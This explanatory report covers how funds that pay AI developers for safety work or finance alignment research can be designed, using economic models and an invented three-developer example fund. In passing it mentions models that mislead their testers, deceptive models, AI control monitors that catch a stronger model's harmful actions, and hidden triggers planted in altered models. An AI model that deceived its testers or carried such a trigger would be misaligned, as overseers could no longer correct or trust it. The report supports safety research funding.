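# Funds that pay AI developers for safety work or finance alignment research: how to design them and how they fail

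## What these funds are and why safety work is underfunded

An AI safety fund is a pool of money for work that lowers the risk of harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, charities and AI companies pay into these funds, many of which give grants to university researchers and independent institutes. Another design would pay AI companies for building and releasing their systems more carefully. The case for either design starts with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have incentives to spend less on safety than everyone else would want.

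Safety work is any work that lowers the risk of harm from AI. Developers do it when they test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft or monitor what it does when customers use it. Alignment research is the part of safety work that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend. It includes working out why a model misleads its testers, but not stopping a thief from copying the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, warns that alignment methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones.

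### Why developers spend too little on safety

Companies in any industry have some reason to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, accidents damage reputations, and courts and regulators can impose costs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) acknowledges these pressures but gives three reasons why they appear weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. Developers and regulators struggle to judge it too, because nobody can check every input a model might receive. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product.

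Economists call this last kind of harm a negative externality, meaning a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra tests that would cut the expected harm from its next model by $200 million. Only $20 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lost sales and lawsuits. The tests would leave society $150 million better off but the developer $30 million worse off, so a company that looked only at its profits would skip them. Lawsuits can push more of the harm back onto the company, but only up to what it can pay. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage loses at most $100 billion, so it has a financial reason to weigh only a tenth of the harm.

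Developers also have less reason to fund safety research because rivals can copy it. A published safety finding is close to what economists call a public good, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. If a company spends $10 million on a method for catching deceptive models and then publishes it, the company bears the whole cost and its competitors get the method for free. Each company therefore has a reason to free ride, which means waiting for others to pay for the research and then using it without paying. A company can prevent this by keeping its method secret, but then every other developer's models stay less safe than they could be.

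Funders make the same argument. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for research from Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, describes basic advances in the field as a global public good. It says commercial incentives are often weaker for this work than for better capabilities and products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or far off. But customers already pay for work that makes a chatbot more reliable next quarter, so a fund that supports it may be paying for something the developer would have done anyway.

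Competition between developers also discourages safety work, which takes time as well as money. Responsible development, as Askell and colleagues use the term, includes delaying a release until there is good evidence that the risk is tolerable, and abandoning projects that don't meet that standard. If the first company to reach the market wins the most customers and gets the scarce chips and staff, a developer that delays may lose the lead.

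A small game with invented payoffs shows how this can trap two developers. If both are careful, each gains 10. If both rush, each gains 6, since neither has pulled ahead and both now sell riskier systems. If one rushes while the other is careful, the one that rushes gains 13 and the careful one gains 3. Each developer gains more by rushing, whatever its rival does, because 13 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 3. So both rush and gain 6 each, though they would have gained 10 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a collective action problem.

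Askell and colleagues give the general condition for escaping it. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will be careful. Being careful is the rational choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is the developer's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes and *d* if both rush. With the numbers above, the left side falls short by 3 at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust helps. Now cut the gain from rushing alone from 13 to 9. The condition holds once *p* exceeds 0.75: a developer will be careful if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will be. The formula therefore offers five things to work on, namely the trust between developers and each of the four payoffs. Askell and colleagues mention "offering a reward for responsible development" as one way to change the payoffs.

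Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for the lead may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model that same month to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities. These facts are consistent with a race, but they do not establish that Anthropic cut any safety work to ship the model.

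Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the theory holds only under certain conditions. Being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failure. The people who run AI companies also care about more than profit. The 2019 paper treats a developer that cares only about profit as a worst case, and a fund designer should do the same. The incentives make underinvestment in safety likely but do not determine how large it will be.

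### Research funds and reward funds

A research fund finances safety research, mostly by people outside the frontier developers. It addresses the copying problem by paying for findings that everyone can use and that no single company has much reason to buy. A current example is the Alignment Project, run by the AI Security Institute. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £27 million available in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said it gave because developers are well placed to do research that needs large models and a lot of computing power, while outside teams can follow ideas that do not suit any one company's plans, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits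 $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

Such grants don't change the incentive to rush. A reward fund tries to change it by paying frontier developers themselves for safety work or safer conduct. In the invented testing case above, a fund that offered the developer $35 million to run the extra tests would turn its $30 million loss into a $5 million gain. A reward fund could also pay a developer to hold back a model until outside testers had finished with it.

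Either kind of fund can use push funding, which pays for work in advance, as a grant does. It can also use pull funding, which promises money for a result and pays only when someone delivers it, as a prize does.

### How the idea developed

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2019 paper, and they said little in it about financial rewards. They focused on how companies could cooperate by correcting false beliefs about rivals, doing joint research, and being more open to outside scrutiny. Near the end they listed four types of incentive for high safety standards. Social incentives work through praise and criticism, and legal ones through penalties. Economic incentives could come from governments, philanthropists, industry or consumers. The fourth type is specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. They did not specify who would pay,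 how much, or for what.

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with a little over $10 million from the four companies and a group of philanthropic donors. The sums have since grown much larger. In 2026 the charitable funder Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the aim as putting rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the frontier developers.

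### Safety funding beside developers' spending

The remaining gap between what outside funders and AI developers spend depends on what one counts. The best list of outside funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that covers eleven grantmakers. For developers, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the Financial Times' figure for OpenAI. The Korea Times article gives Anthropic's costs for 2025, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* gives its figures for the most recent quarter.

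| Figure | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety funding | 2025 | about $550 million | Sum of the grants in the *AI safety funder bulletin*; best guesses, some money counted twice |
| Outside safety funding | 2026, expected | about $1.8 billion | The same |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $34 billion | Total spending, from Stan |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $12.65 billion | Total operating expenses, from The Korea Times |
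| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.5 billion | Total operating expenses, from Digitec |

In 2025, the outside funders gave about 1.2 cents for every dollar that these two developers spent. The funders expect to give roughly three times as much in 2026. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 and a pace of more than $1 billion for 2026, across technical safety research, security and building up the field. But Anthropic's costs have risen faster. The company spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at that rate it spends as much in nine or ten days as the funders expect to give in the whole of 2026.

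These ratios use total spending, which includes the cost of marketing and serving customers. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone that year. Outside funding equals just under 3 cents for every dollar of that amount. The bulletin has no row for government programmes such as the Alignment Project. Its 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that is only loosely an outside funder because it has a large stake in OpenAI.

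Developers also pay for their own safety work. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety in one sample week of July 2026, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. The company cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the 6 percent share held throughout, and if the two measures cover roughly the same activity, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in those six months, about as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the field in all of 2025.

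Safety staff also appear to be a small share of employees, though the figures are similarly uncertain. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the research firm Glass.ai estimated that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or a little over 3 percent, work full-time on safety. The first three companies called the estimate too low but declined to supply their own numbers.

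No ratio of this kind can prove that safety work is underfunded, because nobody knows what the right share would be. The argument that it is underfunded rests on the incentives, and the figures mainly give a sense of scale. Safety work is also short of people, not only money. Coefficient Giving finds more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact. A new fund that adds only cash may bid for the same few researchers.

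### The example fund

This report uses an invented case, "the example fund", to make the choices of a fund's designer easier to follow. Three fictional frontier developers, A, B and C, pay into the fund, which totals $300 million over three years.

As a research fund, the example fund would hold more than eight times as much as the Alignment Project had in February 2026, and its $100 million a year would place it among the larger funders in the field. It would be small as a reward fund, since Anthropic spent $100 million about every half day in the third quarter of 2026. Payments from the fund could cover a set of extra tests at a company of that size, but they would be very small compared with its monthly sales, which averaged about $5.7 billion in the same quarter.

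## Working out what a payment can change

A payment changes a developer's choice only if it exceeds what the developer would lose by choosing the safer option. A fund's designer can estimate that loss before offering any money. The fund can afford to cover the loss for some kinds of safety work, but for others it is far too large.

### The smallest payment that works

Suppose developer A, one of the three companies in the example fund, could add a safety measure to its next model for $200 million. The measure would reduce A's expected losses by $80 million and everyone else's by $600 million. A would therefore lose $120 million by adding it, so a payment above that amount would make the measure worthwhile for A. The payment should stay below $600 million, which is what the measure is worth to everyone else.

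Now suppose the measure also delays the release, and a rival may overtake A in the meantime. If A faces a 10 percent chance of losing $4 billion of business, the delay costs it another $400 million. The payment must then exceed $520 million, which is more than the $300 million the example fund holds. In general, a payment works when

payment > *c* − *s* + *d*

where *c* is the cost of the measure, *s* is what it saves the developer and *d* is the expected loss from falling behind. If the right side is negative, the developer gains from the measure without any payment, and the fund would be buying work that would have happened anyway.

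The delay term can easily outweigh the other two. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, $400 million is about two days of revenue. The delay term is also the hardest for a fund to check, because A knows its release plans and gains by exaggerating the loss.

Much of that $400 million is not a loss to society, because customers who leave A mostly go to B or C. If all three developers delay together, none overtakes the others, and the $400 million loss is avoided. Each then needs a payment of a little over $120 million. If B and C face the same costs as A, the three payments still total more than $360 million, which the example fund cannot cover.

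An all-or-nothing offer could lower the price. Suppose each developer's measure saves each of its rivals $30 million, since an accident at one company damages trust in all of them. A developer that joins then spends $200 million and saves $80 million through its own measure and $60 million through the other two. Its shortfall is $60 million, so the fund has to pay each of the three developers just over that amount, or about $180 million in total. For this to work, the fund must pay nobody if any of the three drops out. A fourth developer outside the agreement would also bring back part of the $400 million, and rivals that agree to delay may breach competition law.

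Several economic models cover the terms in this sum. Their numbers are invented or assumed, so they are better at showing the direction of a payment's effect than its size.

### What the market already pays for

Part of *s*, the developer's own saving, comes from customers who will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled this for ordinary errors such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice, leaving out catastrophic risk. In Tsoy's model, one company provides an AI system to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms pay directly for accidents, but the provider can charge them more for a safer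 system.

The provider may still invest too little, because the firms keep part of the value that its safety work creates. The shortfall depends on the provider's bargaining power and on how well its safety data carries over to the firms' tasks. If both are 0.5 on Tsoy's zero-to-one scales and firms pay by subscription, the provider invests about a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they bargain separately, so no such payment arises. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider could make up the shortfall.

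But that subsidy can leave total safety unchanged. Each firm in the model has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the provider supplies. Say the target is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so the firms add 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 70, the firms cut theirs to 30 and the total stays at 100. Subsidising the provider raises total safety only once the provider supplies more than the firms' target. Paying the firms works better here, since cheaper training raises the target.

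This strengthens the case against funding work that customers already pay for. The problem is likely to be smaller for catastrophic risks, since a travel agency would not have paid to prevent the theft of an AI model. In Tsoy's model, audits and fines raise safety as subsidies do, and they need no public subsidy, but they reduce the companies' profits. Subsidies raise those profits at somebody else's expense.

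### When rivals slow down without being paid

The delay term, *d*, depends on what rivals do, and under some conditions they may hold back for their own reasons. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out those conditions for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, anywhere from a full stop to full speed. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below a firm's full speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

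The result depends on how the disaster rate *λ* that firms face when they race compares with two cut-offs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If *λ* lies between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

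The lower cut-off is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety, and the upper cut-off is the growth a firm gives up when it slows alone. When the danger is above the upper cut-off, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and the disaster rate is constant at 0.3. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If safety advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research changes the developers' behaviour without anyone paying them, because the closer safety is to catching up, the less a developer gives up by waiting for it. This argument for a research fund does not depend on free riding.

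It is hard to know how far a real fund could exploit this. The model takes the speed of safety as given, so it cannot be used to estimate how much $100 million a year would increase it. Racing can also remain stable however close *g* comes to 1, if the risk starts at zero and rises slowly enough with the distance from safety. And if the leader is already too far ahead of safety, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

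A small payment could probably do the most in the middle range. A firm there would prefer that both firms slow down, but it does not gain by slowing against a rival that always races. A fund that paid both to start slowing together might need to pay only once, because each would then have its own reason to continue. The example fund might be able to afford to help three developers agree on a delay, even though it could not afford $520 million for one developer's delay.

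Secrecy makes such an agreement harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. If safety advances at half speed and the lag is six months, a firm that breaks the agreement can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. When the risk is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh propose that outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. A fund could pay for those evaluators with a small fraction of the money needed to compensate a developer for lost business.

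### Rewards, penalties and cheaper computing

A fund that cannot get developers to reach an agreement has to influence them one at a time. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a model of a race between development teams. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

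When the prize is large enough to swamp the other payoffs, the comparison is simple. Two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. Unsafe behaviour spreads under a looser condition, 3*s*(1 − *p*) greater than 1, because an unsafe team also takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, there are three ranges:

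| Risk of losing everything | Better for the teams as a group | What teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | Rushing | Rushing |
| 33 to 78 percent | Safety | Rushing |
| Above 78 percent | Safety | Safety |

Intervention is needed only in the middle range. In the model, a safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up, but either action also slows the team itself. Han and colleagues found that punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more. For example, if the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the rewarding strategy has the advantage over rushing once the risk passes 44 percent.

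When the risk is low, strong penalties suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off. Rewards don't cause this harm, so Han and colleagues suggest using them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and using penalties when it is clear early on that the danger is high.

A fund would need to adjust this advice before using it. A disaster in the model harms only the team that causes it, so "better for the group" leaves out the public. In the example above, $600 million of the $680 million benefit goes to people other than A. Counting the public's losses would shrink the range in which rushing is best and weaken the warning about over-regulation. The model also has rival teams give the rewards, and those teams lose out to safe teams that accept rewards but give none. Safe teams could not outcompete an outside fund in this way, but the fund's contributors may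 try to free ride on one another.

The rewards in this model also consist of speed, which real developers could supply by sharing staff or knowledge. A fund that paid in computing power would provide a similar reward, which the recipient could use to race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the effects of cheaper computing power. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. More performance raises the developer's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe. A disaster hurts every developer, whoever wins.

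Cheaper computing can therefore raise or lower safety. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each. If a 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by half a percent, those odds rise by 19 percent overall. If it lowers them by 2 percent, they fall by 29 percent. For identical developers in this case, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if a 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by more than 1 percent. A higher price would then make a disaster less likely.

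The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. Jensen and colleagues modelled cases in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the subsidised developer paid half price for its computing. Where performance conflicted moderately with safety, subsidising only the more productive developer gave the best result, because a larger lead reduced the competitive pressure on it and let it spend more on safety. Where the conflict was severe, giving no subsidy was best, though subsidising the more productive developer was still better than subsidising the less productive one.

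Subsidising the more careful developer is not always the better choice. It is better if one company thinks safety is hard and its rival thinks it is very easy, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views are closer, the same subsidy can make things worse. If the careful company is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it may be better to subsidise its reckless rival. The reckless company has less reason to neglect safety once it is ahead, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

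In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer always makes the system safe, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can turn its attention to safety. This assumes that developers want better performance only in order to win. The example fund is also too small for this result to apply. It could cover less than 1 percent of Anthropic's yearly computing bill, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and subsidies that small can backfire.

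These results come from solving the model numerically at many test points, so they are patterns in the model rather than theorems. The subsidy also covers all of a developer's computing, whatever its purpose. Jensen and colleagues leave contracts that give a discount only in return for a promised level of safety to later research. Based on their results, a fund should not give out computing power without such a promise.

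### Paying for safety effort or for slower development

A promised level of safety may not be enough if the developer can offset it by racing faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this problem with a model of three developers, from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capabilities research and 5 percent to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.

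Safety knowledge builds up each month and reduces the danger at every later stage, so a developer that arrives later is better prepared. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys what all of them stood to gain. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, with a one-year lead multiplying its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if delaying at that pace would reduce *H* by at least

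*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage from a month's lead and *π* the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3 percent. The industry as a whole would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent. An individual developer requires more because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others.

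The next table gives the probability of catastrophe in this calibration when all three developers follow the same course. The shares are percentages of each developer's computing power.

| Course | Capability research | Safety | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 5 | 75.0 percent |
| Race with 10 percent on safety | 58.9 | 10 | 67.5 percent |
| Race with 25 percent on safety | 75 | 25 | 53.6 percent |
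| Halve research together | 25 | 5 | 65.9 percent |
| Delay together by at most 12 months | 7.7 | 5 | 47 percent |
| Coordinated pace | 0.06 | 5 | 5.8 percent |

Imposing a 25 percent safety share on every developer cuts the probability from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. If developers also coordinate their pace, it falls to 4.1 percent. The difference is partly because racing developers respond to the extra safety by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. Interpolating between Gan's results for other rates of safety learning suggests that the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept their research share at 50 percent. On that estimate, the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction that the safety share would otherwise have produced.

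The comparison with 4.1 percent makes paying for safety effort look weaker than it is, because developers almost stop capability research at the coordinated pace. With the usual 5 percent on safety, a period that would have taken 18 months takes 69. Milder slowdowns achieve much less. Halving research extends the period only to about 22 months, because computing power in the model doubles every six months and makes up for much of the cut. The probability is then 65.9 percent, well above the result for a 25 percent safety share without any agreement on pace. A joint delay of up to a year does somewhat better than the 25 percent share.

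All these figures depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The starting probability of 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing into research, then set the advantage from a month's lead to reproduce that share. Returns to safety spending also diminish quickly by assumption, so five times as much computing for safety produces only about 1.6 times as much learning. This limits what the 25 percent share can achieve. Sales to customers don't count towards the developers' payoff, so in that case they put all their computing into research and safety and serve no customers. A real company needs its revenue, so the model may exaggerate how much faster it would race.

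In Gan's robustness checks, the results mostly keep their direction but not their size. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the coordinated pace lowers it to 3.8 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the period at full speed lasts 36 months, coordination still cuts the probability from 75 to about 4 percent. If that period lasts less than about 13 months, or if the starting probability is below about 12 percent, no prize advantage reproduces the assumed research share. Without safety learning over time, delay would only add danger and nobody would slow down. The results for higher safety shares all start from the 75 percent case, so the fall to 53.6 percent has been tested less than the general finding about coordination.

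The same model gives a rough price for slower development. At the coordinated pace, a developer that sped up and arrived a month earlier would gain about 2.7 percent of its expected earnings. For a company that expected to earn $100 billion, that is $2.7 billion for every month of delay, or nine times the example fund. Paying one developer to slow down would also leave the others free to continue. When one of the three adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the catastrophe probability falls to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction from a rule binding all three. A binding rule needs no payment of this size, because it removes the chance to overtake.

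The example fund also can't afford to pay every developer to devote a large share of its computing to safety. Raising Anthropic's share from about 6 to 25 percent would have shifted about $1.1 billion of computing in the first half of 2026 alone, based on Tom's Hardware's estimate of the company's costs. The fund can pay for particular safety measures, but it can't pay even one large developer to change how it divides its resources overall.

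The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 to combine the two aims by rewarding a shift of resources. The government would first identify which kinds of AI research done by AI systems pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get an incentive to move staff and computing from the riskiest research to safety research, work that makes society more resilient, or serving customers and building applications. The institute does not argue that the risks already justify such a step, but it wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, to write guidelines in advance, including plans for keeping the companies commercially viable.

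This approach has an advantage over paying for safety effort alone because the payment depends on where the resources come from. Suppose A uses 50 units of computing for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. If the fund pays A to raise safety to 25, A can take the extra 20 from its customers and leave its research unchanged. If the fund pays only for units moved from research to safety, A ends up with 30 for research, 25 for safety and 45 for customers. Getting A to move the 20 units from research to customers instead would require a smaller payment, since A would earn revenue from them, but it would add nothing to safety knowledge.

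The contract has to cover the amount of computing A uses for research, as well as the share. If A's total computing doubles in six months, A can halve the share and still do as much research as before. A could also inflate its research plans to earn more for cutting them, or relabel capability work as safety work.

Another risk is that the fund rewards the wrong company. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any policy in this area should avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A scheme that pays companies to stop dangerous research would put them at a disadvantage, because a company that never started such research gets nothing. Paying every developer that stays below a fixed limit would be fairer, but some of the money would go to developers that would have stayed below it anyway.

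The example fund should therefore spend most of its money on specific safety measures that cause little delay, under contracts that stop the recipient from expanding its riskiest research in response. It should pay for slower development only if A, B and C all commit to the same delay. On the invented figures above, one such delay would cost about $180 million. The remaining $120 million could pay for evaluators inside the three companies to confirm that each keeps to the delay, and for research that helps safety work catch up in the meantime.

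## Choosing between grants, prizes and purchase commitments

A fund that knows which safety measures or research it wants has to decide whether to pay before or after the work is done. Grants are push funding, which is paid up front, so the fund loses its money if the work fails. With prizes and purchase commitments, known as pull funding, the fund pays only for results, and a team that fails covers its own costs.

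The choice depends mainly on what the fund knows in advance:

- A grant suits work whose result nobody can specify beforehand, or teams that can't afford to work unpaid.
- A prize suits a clear target that is cheap to check, when the fund can't predict who will reach it.
- A purchase commitment suits a product that someone has to make in quantity.

| | Grant | Prize | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
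| What the fund pays for | Proposed work | A result | Units of a product |
| When it pays | Before or during the work | After judging | As buyers take delivery |
| Who loses if the work fails | The fund | The teams | The makers |
| What the fund has to know first | Which teams are good | What success looks like | Specification, price and quantity |

### Paying in advance

A grantmaker usually publishes a call for proposals, and applicants describe their planned work, team and budget. Reviewers choose which proposals to fund, and the grantmaker pays at the start or in instalments. Recipients report on what they did, but keep the money even if they find nothing.

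The freedom a grant allows is useful when the research question may change. Suppose a team gets a $2 million grant to work out why a model misleads its testers, and learns after six months that the test was flawed. It can spend the remaining money on a better test. If the team were instead competing for a prize to explain the deception, it would earn nothing from that discovery and have little reason to share it.

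The drawback of grants is that the fund has to guess which teams will succeed, and applicants know more about their own abilities than reviewers do. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney (2026) treats this as one of the main arguments for paying after the work is done.

### How a prize attracts teams

To run a prize, a fund publishes a target, a deadline, the prize amount and the name of a judge. Teams that enter pay for their own work. The judge checks the entries against the target, and the fund pays only if there is a winner.

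Suppose the example fund offers $60 million for a device that shows what a data centre's chips are doing, and each team must spend $10 million to compete. If the teams are equally matched and one of them is sure to win, each of *n* teams can expect to gain

60/*n* − 10

in millions of dollars. With three teams, each expects a profit of $10 million. With six, each just breaks even. A seventh would cut everyone's expected winnings to about $8.6 million, less than the cost of competing, so it stays away. The six teams together spend $60 million, the full value of the prize, but much of that pays for the same work six times over.

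All the teams may fail. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of building a working device, independently of the others, and the fund draws lots if several succeed. Five teams now enter, each with expected winnings of about $11.6 million, and a sixth would reduce that to less than $10 million. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 97 percent, and the fund's expected payout is $58.1 million. Giving each of those five teams a $10 million grant would have provided the same chance of success for $50 million.

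The prize is worth the extra money only if the fund doesn't know who the five teams are. If 20 equally convincing teams apply for grants and only five could ever build the device, six grants to teams picked at random would cost $60 million and give a 57 percent chance of success. The prize still gives a 97 percent chance, because a team that knows it can't build the device won't spend $10 million trying.

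Those five teams also need money to compete. If only two of them can raise $10 million, the chance of success drops to 75 percent. Delaney therefore suggests combining push and pull funding. The AI Security Institute did this on a small scale in 2024, when its bounty for tests of dangerous AI abilities offered £2,000 for computing power at the second stage. A larger fund could give many teams small grants to build prototypes and reserve the main prize for a finished device.

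Competitors also have a reason to hide what they learn, including which approaches failed. Delaney proposes awarding smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them. The example fund could split its $60 million into $12 million for a published prototype and $48 million for the finished device. Equally matched teams would still compete for the same total, so just as many should enter, but once the prototype was published, they wouldn't all need to repeat the early work.

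### What a fund gains by waiting to pay

A fund that pays later can invest its money in the meantime. At a yearly return of 26 percent, money doubles in three years, so $30 million set aside today would pay for a $60 million prize. Delaney argues that very high returns could easily make a later prize more than twice as good for the funder as grants paid now.

An unsigned reply to the essay objects that this works only if the funder expects a higher return than the people seeking the prize. A team that could also earn 26 percent a year values $60 million in three years at only $30 million today. If each team must spend $10 million now, the prize attracts three teams instead of six. The fund halves both its cost and the effort it gets, so it gains nothing by waiting.

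The fund gains by waiting if the teams would earn lower returns on their investments than it does. A university laboratory that could earn only 5 percent a year would value the same prize at about $51.8 million, enough to attract five teams. But a start-up whose investors expect high returns would value it at much less. Waiting also postpones the fund's choice of winner. Delaney counts this as another advantage because advanced AI may by then be able to do much of the judging.

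A prize is worth little if the sponsor may not have the money to pay it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI risk. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund never paid the prizes. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then ran a replacement. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest accepted work published from 23 September 2022 onwards and awarded $225,000 to six entries. Writers who had started work for the Future Fund's competition could therefore still compete, but the first prizes were $50,000, a thirtieth of the earlier maximum.

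Even a small doubt about payment reduces the number of teams that enter. If teams think there is a 10 percent chance that the sponsor will default, a $60 million prize is worth $54 million to them. In the simple case where one team is sure to win, that attracts five teams instead of six. Delaney advises placing the prize money with a reputable institution that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. But safe investments earn less. At 4 percent a year, the example fund would have to set aside $53.3 million today, instead of $30 million, to be sure of paying $60 million in three years, so it would lose most of the advantage of high returns.

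### Where prizes suit safety research

Delaney goes through the main areas of safety research and judges how well a prize would suit each.

| Research area | Delaney's verdict | Possible prize |
|---|---|---|
| Compute verification: checking what AI chips are doing | Probably the best fit, since funders know what would help and can specify it in detail | A working device that meets targets for cost and quality |
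| AI control: preventing harm from models that may be misaligned | Between hardware and alignment in how easy results are to check | A monitor that uses a weak model to catch a stronger one's harmful actions |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Suitable for some problems, but methods date quickly | Finding the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers have altered |
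| Alignment science | Too hard to specify a solution in detail | A yearly award chosen by experts |
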